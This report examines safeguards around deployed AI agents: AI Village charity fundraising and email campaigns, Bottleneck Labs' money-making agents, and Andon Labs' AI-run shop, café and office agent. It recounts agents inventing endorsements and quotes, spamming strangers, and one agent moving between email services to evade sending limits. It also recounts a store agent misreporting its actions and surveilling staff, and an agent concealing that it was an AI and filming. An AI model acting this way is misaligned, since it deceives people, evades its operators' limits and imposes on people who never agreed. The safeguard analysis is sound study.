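AI Village agents raised $1,984 for two charities in 2025 and $510 for a third in 2026. Donors paid through fundraising platforms, so the agents never held the money and could not spend it or give it away. This arrangement did not protect the people who received unwanted emails, or a charity that agents falsely described as a user of their software. AI Digest told its agents to stop sending unsolicited emails only after one such email infuriated the programmer Rob Pike on Christmas Day 2025. The agents were still technically able to email anyone, because the ban was only an instruction.

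### The 2025 and 2026 fundraisers

The village's first goal, in April 2025, was to raise as much money as possible for a charity of the agents' choice. Four agents worked on it for about two hours a day over 30 days, according to Tekofsky. The first four ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. During the run, AI Digest replaced all but Claude Sonnet 3.7 with GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

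Claude Sonnet 3.7 also did most of the useful work. It set up a donation page on JustGiving, ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public and sent a press release. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, and AI Digest never worked out why.

The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, which matches the $1,984 total that Binksmith later gave them. A copy of o1's notes published by AI Digest records a target of $7,000, split equally between the charities, so the campaign reached about 28% of its target. The notes also record that $400 had been raised so far. They list both o1 and GPT-4.1 as team members, and those two overlapped only around the twelfth day, so most of the money must have come in after that.

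Tekofsky writes that the main donors were people already watching the agents, but does not say what share they made up. AI Digest's live stream had gathered much of that audience. The donations are therefore weak evidence that agents can persuade strangers to give.

For the village's first anniversary in April 2026, the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders (MSF), with a target of $5,000. AI Digest aimed to run the agents for a similar number of hours. Claude Opus 4.6 created the donation page, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the campaign with it. They built a 29-page website, two YouTube videos, a trivia game and a game about medical supplies, according to AI Digest's model-written summary.

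The agents raised $510 from 17 donors, an average of $30 each. The donation page still showed $505 in June. The other $5 probably came through MSF's own page on another platform, DonorDrive, since AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!* explains that the agents added the two pages' totals together.

The newer agents produced more impressive work but raised about a quarter as much money as the earlier ones. Tekofsky thinks this was mainly because fewer people were excited to follow along, partly because AI Digest had closed the chat to humans and AI agents were no longer a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents with 37 writers, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Promoting to AIs may have brought in at least one donation, from a person called Evan and another copy of Claude Opus 4.6, who mentioned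 talking with the village's agents.

### Payment straight to the charity

AI Village (2026) promised on the 2026 donation page that every donation would go directly to MSF through Every.org, with no platform fee. An agent wrote that promise, but the page also identifies MSF as the charity and gives its US tax number. The evidence for 2025 is less direct because AI Digest names JustGiving as the platform but doesn't describe the payments. JustGiving normally sends the money raised on a charity's fundraising page to the charity, and AI Digest mentions no other arrangement.

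Having donors pay the charity directly is a hard limit because the fundraising agent never has access to the money. Nobody could have talked the agent into handing over donations, as customers talked Claudius into discounts.

The limit covers only donations made on the genuine page. The agents wrote the appeals, chose the links in them, and could have used their browsers to open other payment accounts. A fundraising agent could send donors to the wrong place, as Claudius did with its made-up Venmo account, although AI Digest reports no case of a fundraising agent doing so.

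Donors could also check how much the campaign had raised, because both platforms published live totals. Some other claims in the appeals were harder to check. While the agents still believed the false $232 total for 2025, one of their blog posts celebrated $280 as a milestone. gemini-3-1-pro added a correction to the post, *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, admitting that there was still a long way to go. Anyone who had donated to help break the record had relied on false information, even though MSF received the money.

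A fundraising page also puts the charity's name on an appeal that the charity may not have helped write. If an agent exaggerates or pesters people, some of them will think worse of MSF, even if the money goes straight to MSF.

### Reddit and the Effective Altruism Forum

During the 2025 fundraiser, the agents divided the social media platforms among themselves, and o1 took Reddit. Many Reddit communities accept posts only from users with enough "karma", which are points from other users. o1 therefore tried to earn karma by commenting so it could post appeals later, but Reddit suspended its account for being a bot before it could post any.

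Reddit's enforcement stopped o1, and AI Digest does not mention any rule in the Village that would have stopped it. By then, o1's comments had already taken up the time of readers who presumably thought they were talking to a person. Claude agents were more careful about another barrier and refused to tick boxes that said "I am not a robot".

Claude Sonnet 3.7 posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. The post had no upvotes when the campaign ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) told the forum's readers that MSF's emergency care was one of the highest-impact uses of donations "according to EA-aligned analysis", but did not name the analysis. Many of the forum's readers compare charities in detail, so they were unlikely to accept the claim without a source.

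Two progress reports by Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) in the forum's open discussion thread received negative scores. In the first, the model thanked everyone who had "read, upvoted, or supported this so far" and announced $65 from two donors. Readers could at least see that the author was a bot, vote the comments down and scroll past them. The same model also tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong, two other discussion sites, where its writing did not pass as human.

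### About 300 emails

The email campaigns began in autumn 2025. In two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. By Tekofsky's count, most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims, though AI Digest gives no exact number. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. An earlier version of Tekofsky's article said the agents had "sent" 300 emails, and others have repeated that wording.

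The agents sent their first batch of emails while working on a goal to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that helps people find out which benefits they might be eligible for, and the Claude agents wrote to charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, and two of its representatives separately turned the agents down.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach". It told the other agents that the charity had validated the tool and that they could use this as "social proof". The claim grew as the agents repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but o3 had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally", although its own notes still recorded the rejection.

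The agents used Heifer's name to mislead other charities, though Heifer had only answered its mail. A charity that believed them might have spent staff time on the tool or recommended it to people who needed benefits.

The second batch of emails promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts. No agent had misreported a reply this time, but most still started making things up after about five to ten emails, having begun truthfully. Opus 4.1 said that many teachers already used the game in class, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up quotations from teachers. Sonnet 3.7 also invented player numbers, which it described in its reasoning only as "metrics to demonstrate relevance".

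Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all of them truthful. Seven may be too few to reveal a problem, since some of the Claude agents took a long time to start making false claims. But GPT-5 also sent only seven, and its emails contained made-up endorsements.

The best protection for recipients was that the agents were bad at finding email addresses. Nobody had designed this as a safeguard, and it stopped working within weeks.

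### The email to Rob Pike

On 25 December 2025 the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank well-known programmers. One was Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of storing text on computers.

Willison (2025) explains in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* that the agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change to Go's code on GitHub, which displays the full email address of the change's author. The agent wrote and sent its message about six minutes later. It had already emailed Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who created other programming languages, and it went on to consider Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

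The agent confirmed that it had clicked "Send", that a "Message sent" notice had appeared, and that its sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 emails. None of these checks addressed whether Pike would want the email.

Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a stream of abuse for the people responsible, and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. He accused them of wrecking the planet and society while having their "vile machines" thank him for striving for simpler software.

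Willison objected to letting agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He argued that a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He thought AI Digest had missed this point when it wrote about the 300 emails in November, because it focused on their false claims, and to him it was obvious that agents would make mistakes. His objection would apply equally to an accurate email, and Pike was not angry about how the thank-you note described his career.

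Willison also criticised the signature, "Claude Opus 4.5". Some people were outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with running the experiment.

Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so AI Digest had not "really grappled with" the problem. The agents had email accounts because AI Digest wanted to see how well they could do real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event. Binksmith thought the emails had probably wasted very little of people's time, but admitted that the reaction was worse than AI Digest had predicted. He accepted that AI Digest should probably have acted when the agents began emailing charities.

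AI Digest added a line to the agents' prompt telling them not to send unsolicited emails, and sent them messages with the same instruction. The agents kept their Google accounts and browsers, and no software checked whom they wrote to. Binksmith said that the agents had followed the new rule so far.

Willison first thought it would be better to disable the email accounts, then realised that the agents would still need an instruction, because an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere. AI Digest could have combined the two approaches by limiting the village's accounts to approved recipients and telling the agents not to open others. The limit would have stopped the email to Pike, because the agent sent it from its normal Gmail account. To email a stranger, an agent would then have had to look for a way around the limit, which is much less likely to happen through simple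 enthusiasm.

### The approval tool

The December rule covered emails and did not stop Gemini from posting its appeals on the Effective Altruism Forum in early April 2026. Later that month, AI Digest gave the agents a tool for requesting approval of unsolicited outreach. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the agents must use it before contacting real people or posting on websites meant mainly for humans.

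The agent submits the recipient and text of its message, and AI Digest's staff approve or refuse the request. They approve it only if the message should provide substantial value to the recipient. A thank-you note to Pike would probably fail this test. AI Digest introduced the test because agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be, or did not consider whether they would be useful.

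The tool adds the human review that Willison had asked for, but it relies on the agents following their prompts, which instruct them not to go ahead if staff refuse a request. The agents still send emails from their own accounts, so the tool cannot block a message. In 2025, Andon Labs' vending agents could not send an email until a person released it.

AI Digest has published more than a year of the village's data for researchers. They could use it to test how well the rule works by comparing the agents' sent emails with the requests staff approved and counting the emails sent without approval.

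The agents seem to have taken the rule seriously. In the fundraising post *$320 Raised for MSF!*, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) described it as a strict rule from the village's human administrators. A bug dropped every request on the tool's first day, and AI Digest's summary describes later approvals as slow. The test also rules out a lot of ordinary fundraising, because an email asking a stranger for money mostly benefits the charity, and it is hard to argue that it gives the recipient substantial value. This may have cost MSF some donations, but the campaign was doing poorly before the tool arrived.

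It makes sense that agents do not need approval to answer people who wrote to them first. They also do not need approval to contact AIs outside the village, which is harder to justify when an agent can post 187,270 comments on one small site. The other writers there may be AIs, but people usually pay for the servers and for the models that read the comments.

### Two competitions with different rules

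Bottleneck Labs ran seven agents without such rules and gave them a one-line prompt: "Make as much money as you can, starting now." According to Bottleneck Labs, the agents sent 2,797 emails in 72 hours and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself.

The agent running on Grok 4.5 set up a CV-rewriting service. It collected about 780 email addresses from Hacker News threads, including 373 from a thread where job seekers had posted their contact details. It offered these people a free CV check and a paid rewrite. Some replied "STOP" or "stop spamming me". One complained publicly about getting roughly three emails a day since posting in the thread.

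These people had published their email addresses so that employers could reach them. They had arguably agreed to hear about jobs, but not to receive repeated advertisements from an agent. They also couldn't easily ignore their email, since any message might have been a job offer.

Limits on individual services did little to contain the agent running on Qwen 3.8, which moved to another service each time it reached one. After reaching its email provider's limit, it bought a subscription to a second service, Mailjet, and sent another 113 emails before Mailjet temporarily blocked it. It then sent invoices through Stripe. It considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided that this was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free check of their code.

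Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent only after strangers complained, so it was in effect relying on them to monitor the agent. Voiding an invoice prevents the recipient from paying it by mistake, but the recipient has still lost the time spent working out what it was.

The company had reason to expect trouble, because it had already given one agent a small app business for 24 hours. That agent "Lied, Spammed, and Lost $447", according to the headline of Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. The company then repeated the experiment with seven agents for three times as long.

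In MMM-Bench, by contrast, Andon Labs banned cold outreach from the start, and every sale came through Google Ads. That is what one would expect if the agents obeyed the ban, although it does not prove that none of them sent a cold email. Ads also reach strangers, but websites choose to sell the space, and the agent pays for each click. The $1,000 balance therefore limited how much the agents could advertise, whereas it would barely have limited how much they could email.

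The ban probably made a difference, but the two competitions also used different models. Bottleneck Labs' agents behaved very differently even under the same prompt. The GPT 5.6 Sol agent gave up on cold messages after 20 went unanswered, while the Grok agent emailed hundreds of people. Running the same models with and without the ban would show how much it changes their behavior.

### Experiments on people who had not agreed

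AI Digest gives agents email because it thinks nobody can learn how they handle real tasks if they can't deal with the real world. *My pitch for the AI Village* argues more broadly that watching the agents teaches the public and researchers about their abilities, tendencies and weaknesses. It also mentions the objection that the project could add to AI hype and help AI companies.

The money the agents raise does little to justify the village, so the benefit has to come from what people learn. By mid-2026 the village cost about $10,000 a month to run, and the whole MSF campaign raised $510. The comparison is not exact, because most of the agents were doing other things, but AI Digest could have helped MSF more by donating what it spent on computing.

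The emails about Heifer showed how one agent's misreading can become a false claim that other agents share. The emails about the game showed that agents can also gradually start making things up without such a misreading. A short test with one email per agent would probably have missed both problems.

But AI Digest did not need to deliver the emails to find this out. Most of them never arrived, and Tekofsky found the false claims by reading what the agents had written. If AI Digest had intercepted every email, as Andon Labs did with Claudius, it would have had almost the same evidence, without the two replies from Heifer that set off the first series of false claims. Volunteers could have written replies like those. AI Digest could recruit charities, journalists and programmers who agree to hear from agents, and let the agents email only them.

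Volunteers would make the test less realistic, because they would know that an AI might contact them and would probably be more patient than Pike. AI Digest could not have learned from them how angry some people would be. But it could have asked a few programmers beforehand how they would feel about a thank-you letter from an AI, and some would surely have said it would anger them.

Consent also covers what happens to the reply. The email to Pike ended with a notice that all conversations with the AI system were public by default, so someone who had never heard of the village would have to read to the end to learn that a reply might appear online. The notice is honest and useful, but it comes after the agent has involved the person in the experiment.

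Binksmith was probably right that each email wasted little time. If a person spends 30 seconds on an unwanted message, a few dozen take less than half an hour in total. The 2,797 emails from Bottleneck Labs' agents would have taken about 23 hours if people had received and read them all. But Pike was complaining about the insult he felt, not the lost time.

The burden on each recipient also depends on how many operators do the same thing. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (September 2026) reported on iLands, a start-up whose agents did useless tasks for people and then begged them for money. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes half a dozen emails that its writer got in two days from iLands agents offering to do research. The agents were seeking work to buy more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. An operator whose agents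 have to earn their own running costs has a reason to let them keep asking, whereas AI Digest gains nothing when its agents send more email and can stop them without losing income.

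## What protected workers and suppliers once agents had cards, leases and staff?

In 2026 Andon Labs put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where they could order goods without a person approving each purchase. By 11 May the café had used more than $16,000 of its budget and made $5,700 in sales. The shop's staff were better protected than suppliers and public officials, because Andon Labs employed them itself and guaranteed their pay. The guarantee protected their wages from an agent's mistakes but did not prevent the mistakes. In August the shop's agent recommended dismissing an employee in a review that people at Andon Labs had prompted, and those people made the final decision.

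### What the agents took over and what people kept

At Andon Market, Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and supplied the money, then left almost everything else to its agent, Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna's only two rules were to spend less than $100,000 and to turn a profit. The founders did not expect the store to make much money.

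The employees do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants such as the store lead, Felix Johnson, greeting customers and restocking shelves, while Luna deals with vendors. The employees know that their manager is an AI.

Andon Labs signed the lease, so the landlord can demand rent from the company even if Luna has spent its whole budget. Under the employment contracts, Andon Labs would also still owe the staff their wages. Lichtenberg reports that the staff have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. In its launch post, the company promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone, adding "For now."

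Guaranteed pay can still be unfair. SFist reported in an April headline that Luna was paying female employees less, and *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) links to it. A difference in pay might reflect different jobs or experience, but Andon Labs could only find that out by checking the offers Luna made.

In Stockholm, the agent, Mona, arranged a café's electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish*, an Associated Press report (Brooks, 2026). Mona also screened applicants for the barista job, interviewed them by phone and made the offers.

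The authorities still had to grant the permits, a check independent of Andon Labs. The permit process also influenced where the café opened. Petersson told Latent Space that permits to sell food would take about four months in San Francisco but two weeks in Stockholm.

A company is also legally behind the café. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* identifies it as Vectorview AB, based on the café's website. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. The company's existence partly answers that question, because a customer could bring a claim against it, though this would not make the food any safer.

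### Empty shifts, cameras and false statements

Luna got the shop ready for opening day but forgot to schedule any staff. People who later tried to visit on a weekend found the shop closed. Luna said it had decided to close on weekends in the early phase to give the team a break, but its scheduling tools showed that it had assigned people to work those weekends. Backlund said Luna had lost track of the tools and begun keeping the schedule in its own text files, which became a mess. It then seems to have decided, after talking with employees, not to open.

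An employee whose pay depended on the hours in Luna's files could have lost a weekend's wages this way. Guaranteed pay should prevent that, but the shop still lost sales. Scheduling software that kept the only valid timetable and alerted a person when a shift was empty would have dealt with the cause.

In April, NBC News reported more serious problems in *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* According to the OECD's summary of the coverage, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna made false statements about its actions, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The OECD uses software to write these summaries from news reports, so the details need some caution.

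The summary attributes the attempted hire to a system error. Afghanistan comes first in many alphabetical lists of countries, so Luna may have left the wrong country selected on an online form. If so, the mistake was probably harmless, but a worker in Afghanistan could have spent time applying for a job they could never do.

Luna runs the shop partly through its security cameras, and the OECD summary lists the surveillance of workers among the direct harms. Many shops have cameras, but a human manager rarely has time to watch them all day. An agent can check the images as often as its operator will pay for. Guaranteed pay doesn't limit this surveillance. Andon Labs could limit it by giving Luna images only when the shop is closed or after a suspected theft.

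One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) in August that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and described Luna, his manager, as "a damn near non-entity". He had worked there part-time since the shop opened and was more worried about Luna's failure to make money than about how it treated him. He is only one of the three people Luna had hired by then, and not the one who lost their job.

He had reason to worry about the money. The shop had ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop had not made a profit by mid-August.

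### Did forgotten orders cause the café's losses?

Brooks reported on 11 May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget of more than $21,000. Landymore subtracts the remaining money from the original budget to get more than $16,000 spent. If the sales money went into the same account, total spending was over $21,700.

Mona's orders for a tiny café included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, saying that Mona "completely forgets" any order that drops out of it.

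Forgetting can explain duplicate orders, but Mona also made other kinds of mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of 120 eggs that Mona ordered although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. To deal with spoiling fresh tomatoes, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. It had already bought a large amount of tomatoes two weeks before the café opened, and they rotted.

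| Mistake | Would a record of past orders have helped? | What else might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of gloves and napkins | Yes, if Mona placed several orders; no, if it placed one huge order | A maximum quantity based on expected use |
| Too much bread on some days | Probably | Daily sales figures |
| No bread on other days | No, because Mona missed the bakeries' deadlines | An automatic reminder or standing order |
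| 120 eggs | No | A list of the kitchen's equipment |
| Canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | No | A check against the menu |
| Fresh tomatoes two weeks early | No | Delivery dates and shelf life |

These orders probably account for only a small part of the spending. If gloves cost 5 to 10 cents each, 3,000 of them cost $150 to $300. The napkins, first-aid kits, eggs and canned tomatoes might bring the total to about $600, or less than 4% of $16,000. Brooks reports that much of the money went to one-time setup costs. Landymore therefore exaggerates in writing that Mona used up more than three quarters of the budget on needless supplies.

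The later figures suggest that low sales were a bigger problem than wasteful orders, and a perfect memory for orders would not have fixed them. In its first three and a half weeks, the café took in about $250 a day. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. If a customer spends $8, ten sales bring in $80, less than a day's wages for a barista. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

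The café was still open six months after its budget fell below $5,000. It had few customers and still had to pay staff, so Andon Labs presumably added money or covered some costs separately. This is good for the baristas, who keep their jobs while the agent struggles. But it means the original $21,000 did not limit what the café could cost its operator.

### What the baristas and outsiders had to deal with

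Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which Brooks calls a "workplace no-no" in Sweden. When it missed a bakery's deadline, the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also warned a barista about an event for 150 people that was not going to happen, according to InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026).

The baristas found some humour in this and put Mona's strangest purchases in view of customers, on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They also corrected some of its plans, as with the eggs, but usually after it had bought the goods.

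Andon Labs could prevent the late messages more easily than the bad orders. Slack can schedule messages, so the software around Mona could hold anything Mona wrote at night until the next shift. It would need an exception for emergencies, and a person could decide what counted as one. Without such a limit, the baristas have to choose between ignoring their manager and working in their free time.

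A supplier loses out if an agent cancels late, disputes the bill or takes up staff time with confused requests. But a wholesaler that sells 3,000 gloves and gets paid has made a good sale, even if the buyer didn't need them. Mona's bread orders seem to have caused more trouble for the café than for the bakeries, because the bakeries enforced their deadlines.

Some suppliers to the San Francisco shop carried more of the risk. In a post 13 days after opening, Luna wrote on behalf of Andon Market that it had secured consignment deals and built relationships with local artists. Suppliers on consignment normally get paid only when their goods sell. If Luna closes the shop for a weekend by mistake, an artist with work on the shelves may lose a sale. Andon Labs' promise of guaranteed pay applies to employees, so it would not cover that loss.

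Public officials had no commercial reason to deal with the agent. Mona applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit with a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, which summarises Willison's post. As with the email to Rob Pike, Willison objected that the agent was taking up the time of people who had not agreed to take part.

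The police could reject a poor application, and Mona did eventually get the permit. But an official had to notice the problem first, so a public office did part of the checking of the agent's work. A barista could have checked the sketch with a tape measure in a few minutes before Mona sent it.

### The dismissal of August 2026

When Luna set up the shop, it wrote an attendance policy in the staff handbook. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. For months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the employee's contract. Andon Labs says the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory.

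There were other problems besides lateness. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed, then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee said they were going out while nobody else was there to watch the shop, and Luna told them to "STOP". Luna could give orders, but it had no physical means of keeping the employee in the shop or taking back the card.

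Andon Labs then intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Luna recommended dismissal only after further guidance from Andon Labs, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.

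People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Luna had advised doing it in a conversation, which meant that a person would have to do it. In Barmann's account, Luna had a larger role, going through the termination process and informing the employee and the other staff. Both accounts could be true if Luna prepared the process and wrote the messages, but Andon Labs had the legal power to end the contract.

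Luna then rushed to fill the vacancy. It recommended a candidate who may have been underqualified and had missed the first interview, even though the shop had just lost an employee over reliability.

Andon Labs said this was the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's admission that this was "a single event". The company also acknowledged that Luna had needed a nudge. More accurately, Luna recommended a dismissal after its operator had raised the question, pointed it to the policy and guided it past its first answer.

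Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, and rejected the idea that Luna had been more ruthless. Luna's forgetfulness helped this employee, but it could equally harm another, for example if Luna forgot that it had excused someone's lateness because of a medical appointment. A reviewer who relied on Luna's memory would miss the mistake. To protect the employee, the reviewer would have to check the timesheets and original messages and ask the employee for their side.

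The human review was also less independent than it sounds, because the company that checked Luna's recommendation had already asked whether the employee should stay and had responded to a milder proposal with more guidance. The outcome was probably reasonable given 17 late arrivals. In a closer case, an employee would be better off with a right of appeal to someone who had not helped prompt the agent.

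Petersson worries about later models. He told Inc. magazine that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless and follow goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. Luna was patient with staff, but that is weak evidence of how another model would treat them, especially one that, unlike Luna, remembered its own handbook.

### Bengt, the office agent

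Andon Labs gave the most freedom to Bengt, a version of its vending-machine agent that runs in the company's own office. The founders told Latent Space that the AI companies hosting the vending machines move slowly and that their bureaucracy makes it impossible to add things like a camera. In its own office, Andon Labs could give Bengt a phone number, a camera, internet access and a terminal for running code, in addition to the unlimited email and spending it already had.

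Lukas Petersson said they monitored Bengt quite closely and made sure it did nothing bad. The founders did not mention a budget or an approval step, though the company's bank balance or card must have limited spending. The main safeguard was therefore that the people watching Bengt could step in. Most of the people it dealt with every day were the staff who had built it.

They asked Bengt to train a face recognition model on the office staff. Every half hour it tried to identify as many people as it could through the camera. Bengt then offered to buy Backlund something from Amazon if he stood in front of the camera for a good picture.

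Backlund could laugh this off because he ran the company. An employee managed by an agent might find it harder to refuse, especially if the same agent decided their shifts. Andon Labs would have needed a consent rule, and preferably software that let Bengt store images only of people who had agreed. A spending limit would not have solved the problem, since the gifts could be cheap.

When the founders told Bengt to make a small sum of money, it signed up as both a worker and a customer on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. It was looking for jobs it could pass on to someone else at a profit. It also started a design studio and tried to sell simple image files for $100 each.

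Bengt later hired somebody from outside the office to put together a gym. According to *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Andon Labs' account of the episode, Bengt phoned the worker with instructions, watched the job through its camera, paid and left a good review. Andon Labs acknowledges that Bengt did not tell the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching.

The worker, Vadim, had guessed from its voice on the phone that Bengt was a bot. He thought it was funny and had no complaints, and Bengt had paid ten times the minimum wage. But he could not have guessed from the voice that a camera was recording his work. Close monitoring of Bengt did not help him, because the people doing it either did not notice the omission or let the job go ahead.

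Andon Labs said it would make sure Bengt disclosed both facts next time. It could add this instruction to Bengt's prompt, but having the phone system play a short notice at the start of each call would be more reliable. A sign beside the camera would also work even if Bengt didn't mention the camera.

### Controlled tests or publicity?

Andon Labs argues it is better to find these problems now, in a few small businesses where it guarantees the pay, than after many companies have put agents in charge of staff. Lukas Petersson told Latent Space that the company wants to collect examples of what makes an AI a bad employer, so that people can build systems humans are happy to work for. He also told Fortune that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, which are among the strictest in Europe.

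The inspection counts in the café's favour because outsiders conducted it. But Lichtenberg relies on Petersson's account of it and does not describe what the inspectors examined. A café could have safe equipment and proper contracts even if its manager sent messages at night. Andon Labs could strengthen its case by publishing the inspectors' findings.

Critics doubt that the experiments are worth the trouble they cause. Barmann says Andon Market has no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up behind it, although he adds that it may be a sign of what ordinary businesses will do. Karakaya compares the café to opening Pandora's box, and warns that overlooked mistakes can harm people without the right organisation around the agent. The Ukrainian restaurateur Artem Yatsenko, quoted by InternetUA, attributes the trouble to Andon Labs telling the AI to run a café without giving it a proper framework,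 rather than to the AI being stupid.

Yatsenko's objection applies to many of the café's mistakes. A new human manager would normally get a list of equipment, a menu and the bakeries' deadlines, or would walk around the kitchen and ask. Andon Labs left Mona to work out the operational details and ask for new tools if it needed them. This approach shows how well an agent can organise a business by itself, but it is a poor test of how an agent would perform with ordinary preparation.

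The experiments can be both useful research and good publicity. The publicity may help the research, since journalists found and reported problems that the company might have described more gently. But it also gives Andon Labs a reason to prefer a striking description, such as an AI firing a human, to a more exact one. In its Y Combinator profile, Andon Labs calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", yet it relied on people to review the dismissal.

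Workers bore only part of the risk. Andon Labs took on the financial risk for its shop staff, who also knew who their manager would be. They still had to put up with cameras and muddled schedules, and the baristas in Stockholm got messages at night. Outsiders had less protection, as nobody paid the police for the time they spent on Mona's sketch. Applications to public offices are rare enough that Andon Labs could have a person check every one without slowing the café much.

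## Which of these safeguards would fail with more capable agents?

Monitoring and human review would get weaker with more capable agents, because they depend heavily on what the agent writes. A rule in a prompt would work only as long as the agent followed it. Safeguards that rest on a bank, an employment contract or a charity's own payment page would probably keep working. Some safeguards would be needed less, since more capable agents make fewer pricing mistakes and seem harder to fool with forged documents. But in simulations, several of Anthropic's stronger models have lied about refunds or colluded with competitors on prices.

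### Why each safeguard worked

A safeguard can work because something outside the agent enforces it, such as a bank that declines a payment, because the agent isn't capable enough to get around it, or because the agent never tries. The deployments rarely show which reason applies, since a limit that an agent never tests could be strong or weak. The table is therefore a judgement based on what the agents did.

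| Safeguard | Why it worked, where it did | Likely effect of a more capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spending caps | Outside the agent: a bank or card company declines the payment | Still limits cash, but earnings raise the cap and suppliers may offer credit |
| Approval of purchases | Outside the agent: it had no way to pay. Lack of ability: its worst orders were absurd | The block holds, but the person has more trouble spotting a bad order |
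| Review of emails | Andon Labs: outside the agent, which could not send mail itself. AI Village: the agents did not try to avoid the rule | Andon Labs' block holds, but harmful emails look more normal. AI Village's rule still depends on obedience |
| Written procedures | The agent did not try to avoid them | Better memory helps, but so does skill at justifying exceptions |
| Manager agent | It mostly did not work | Harder to fool, but it may approve of profitable dishonesty |
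| Monitoring | The agents rarely tried to hide anything and often wrote down their plans | Weakens a great deal if agents hide their plans or stop writing them down |
| Payment straight to a charity | Outside the agent: donors paid the charity. The agents also did not try to divert them | Holds on the genuine page, but an agent could send donors to another |
| Formal employment by the operator | Outside the agent: contracts and employment law | Still protects wages, but not privacy, and not people who aren't employees |

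A bank account without an overdraft limits an agent's spending however capable the agent is. But if the only cap is the account balance, it rises as the business earns money. In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into about $8,017 over a simulated year, according to Inc. An operator who intended $500 as the spending limit would have an agent that could spend about sixteen times that by the end of the year. The operator would still have put in only $500, but the agent could buy far more advertising or computing power, and so affect more outsiders. MMM-Bench did not test this because none of its businesses made a profit. A weekly transfer of anything above $500 to an account the agent can't access would keep the cap where the operator set it.

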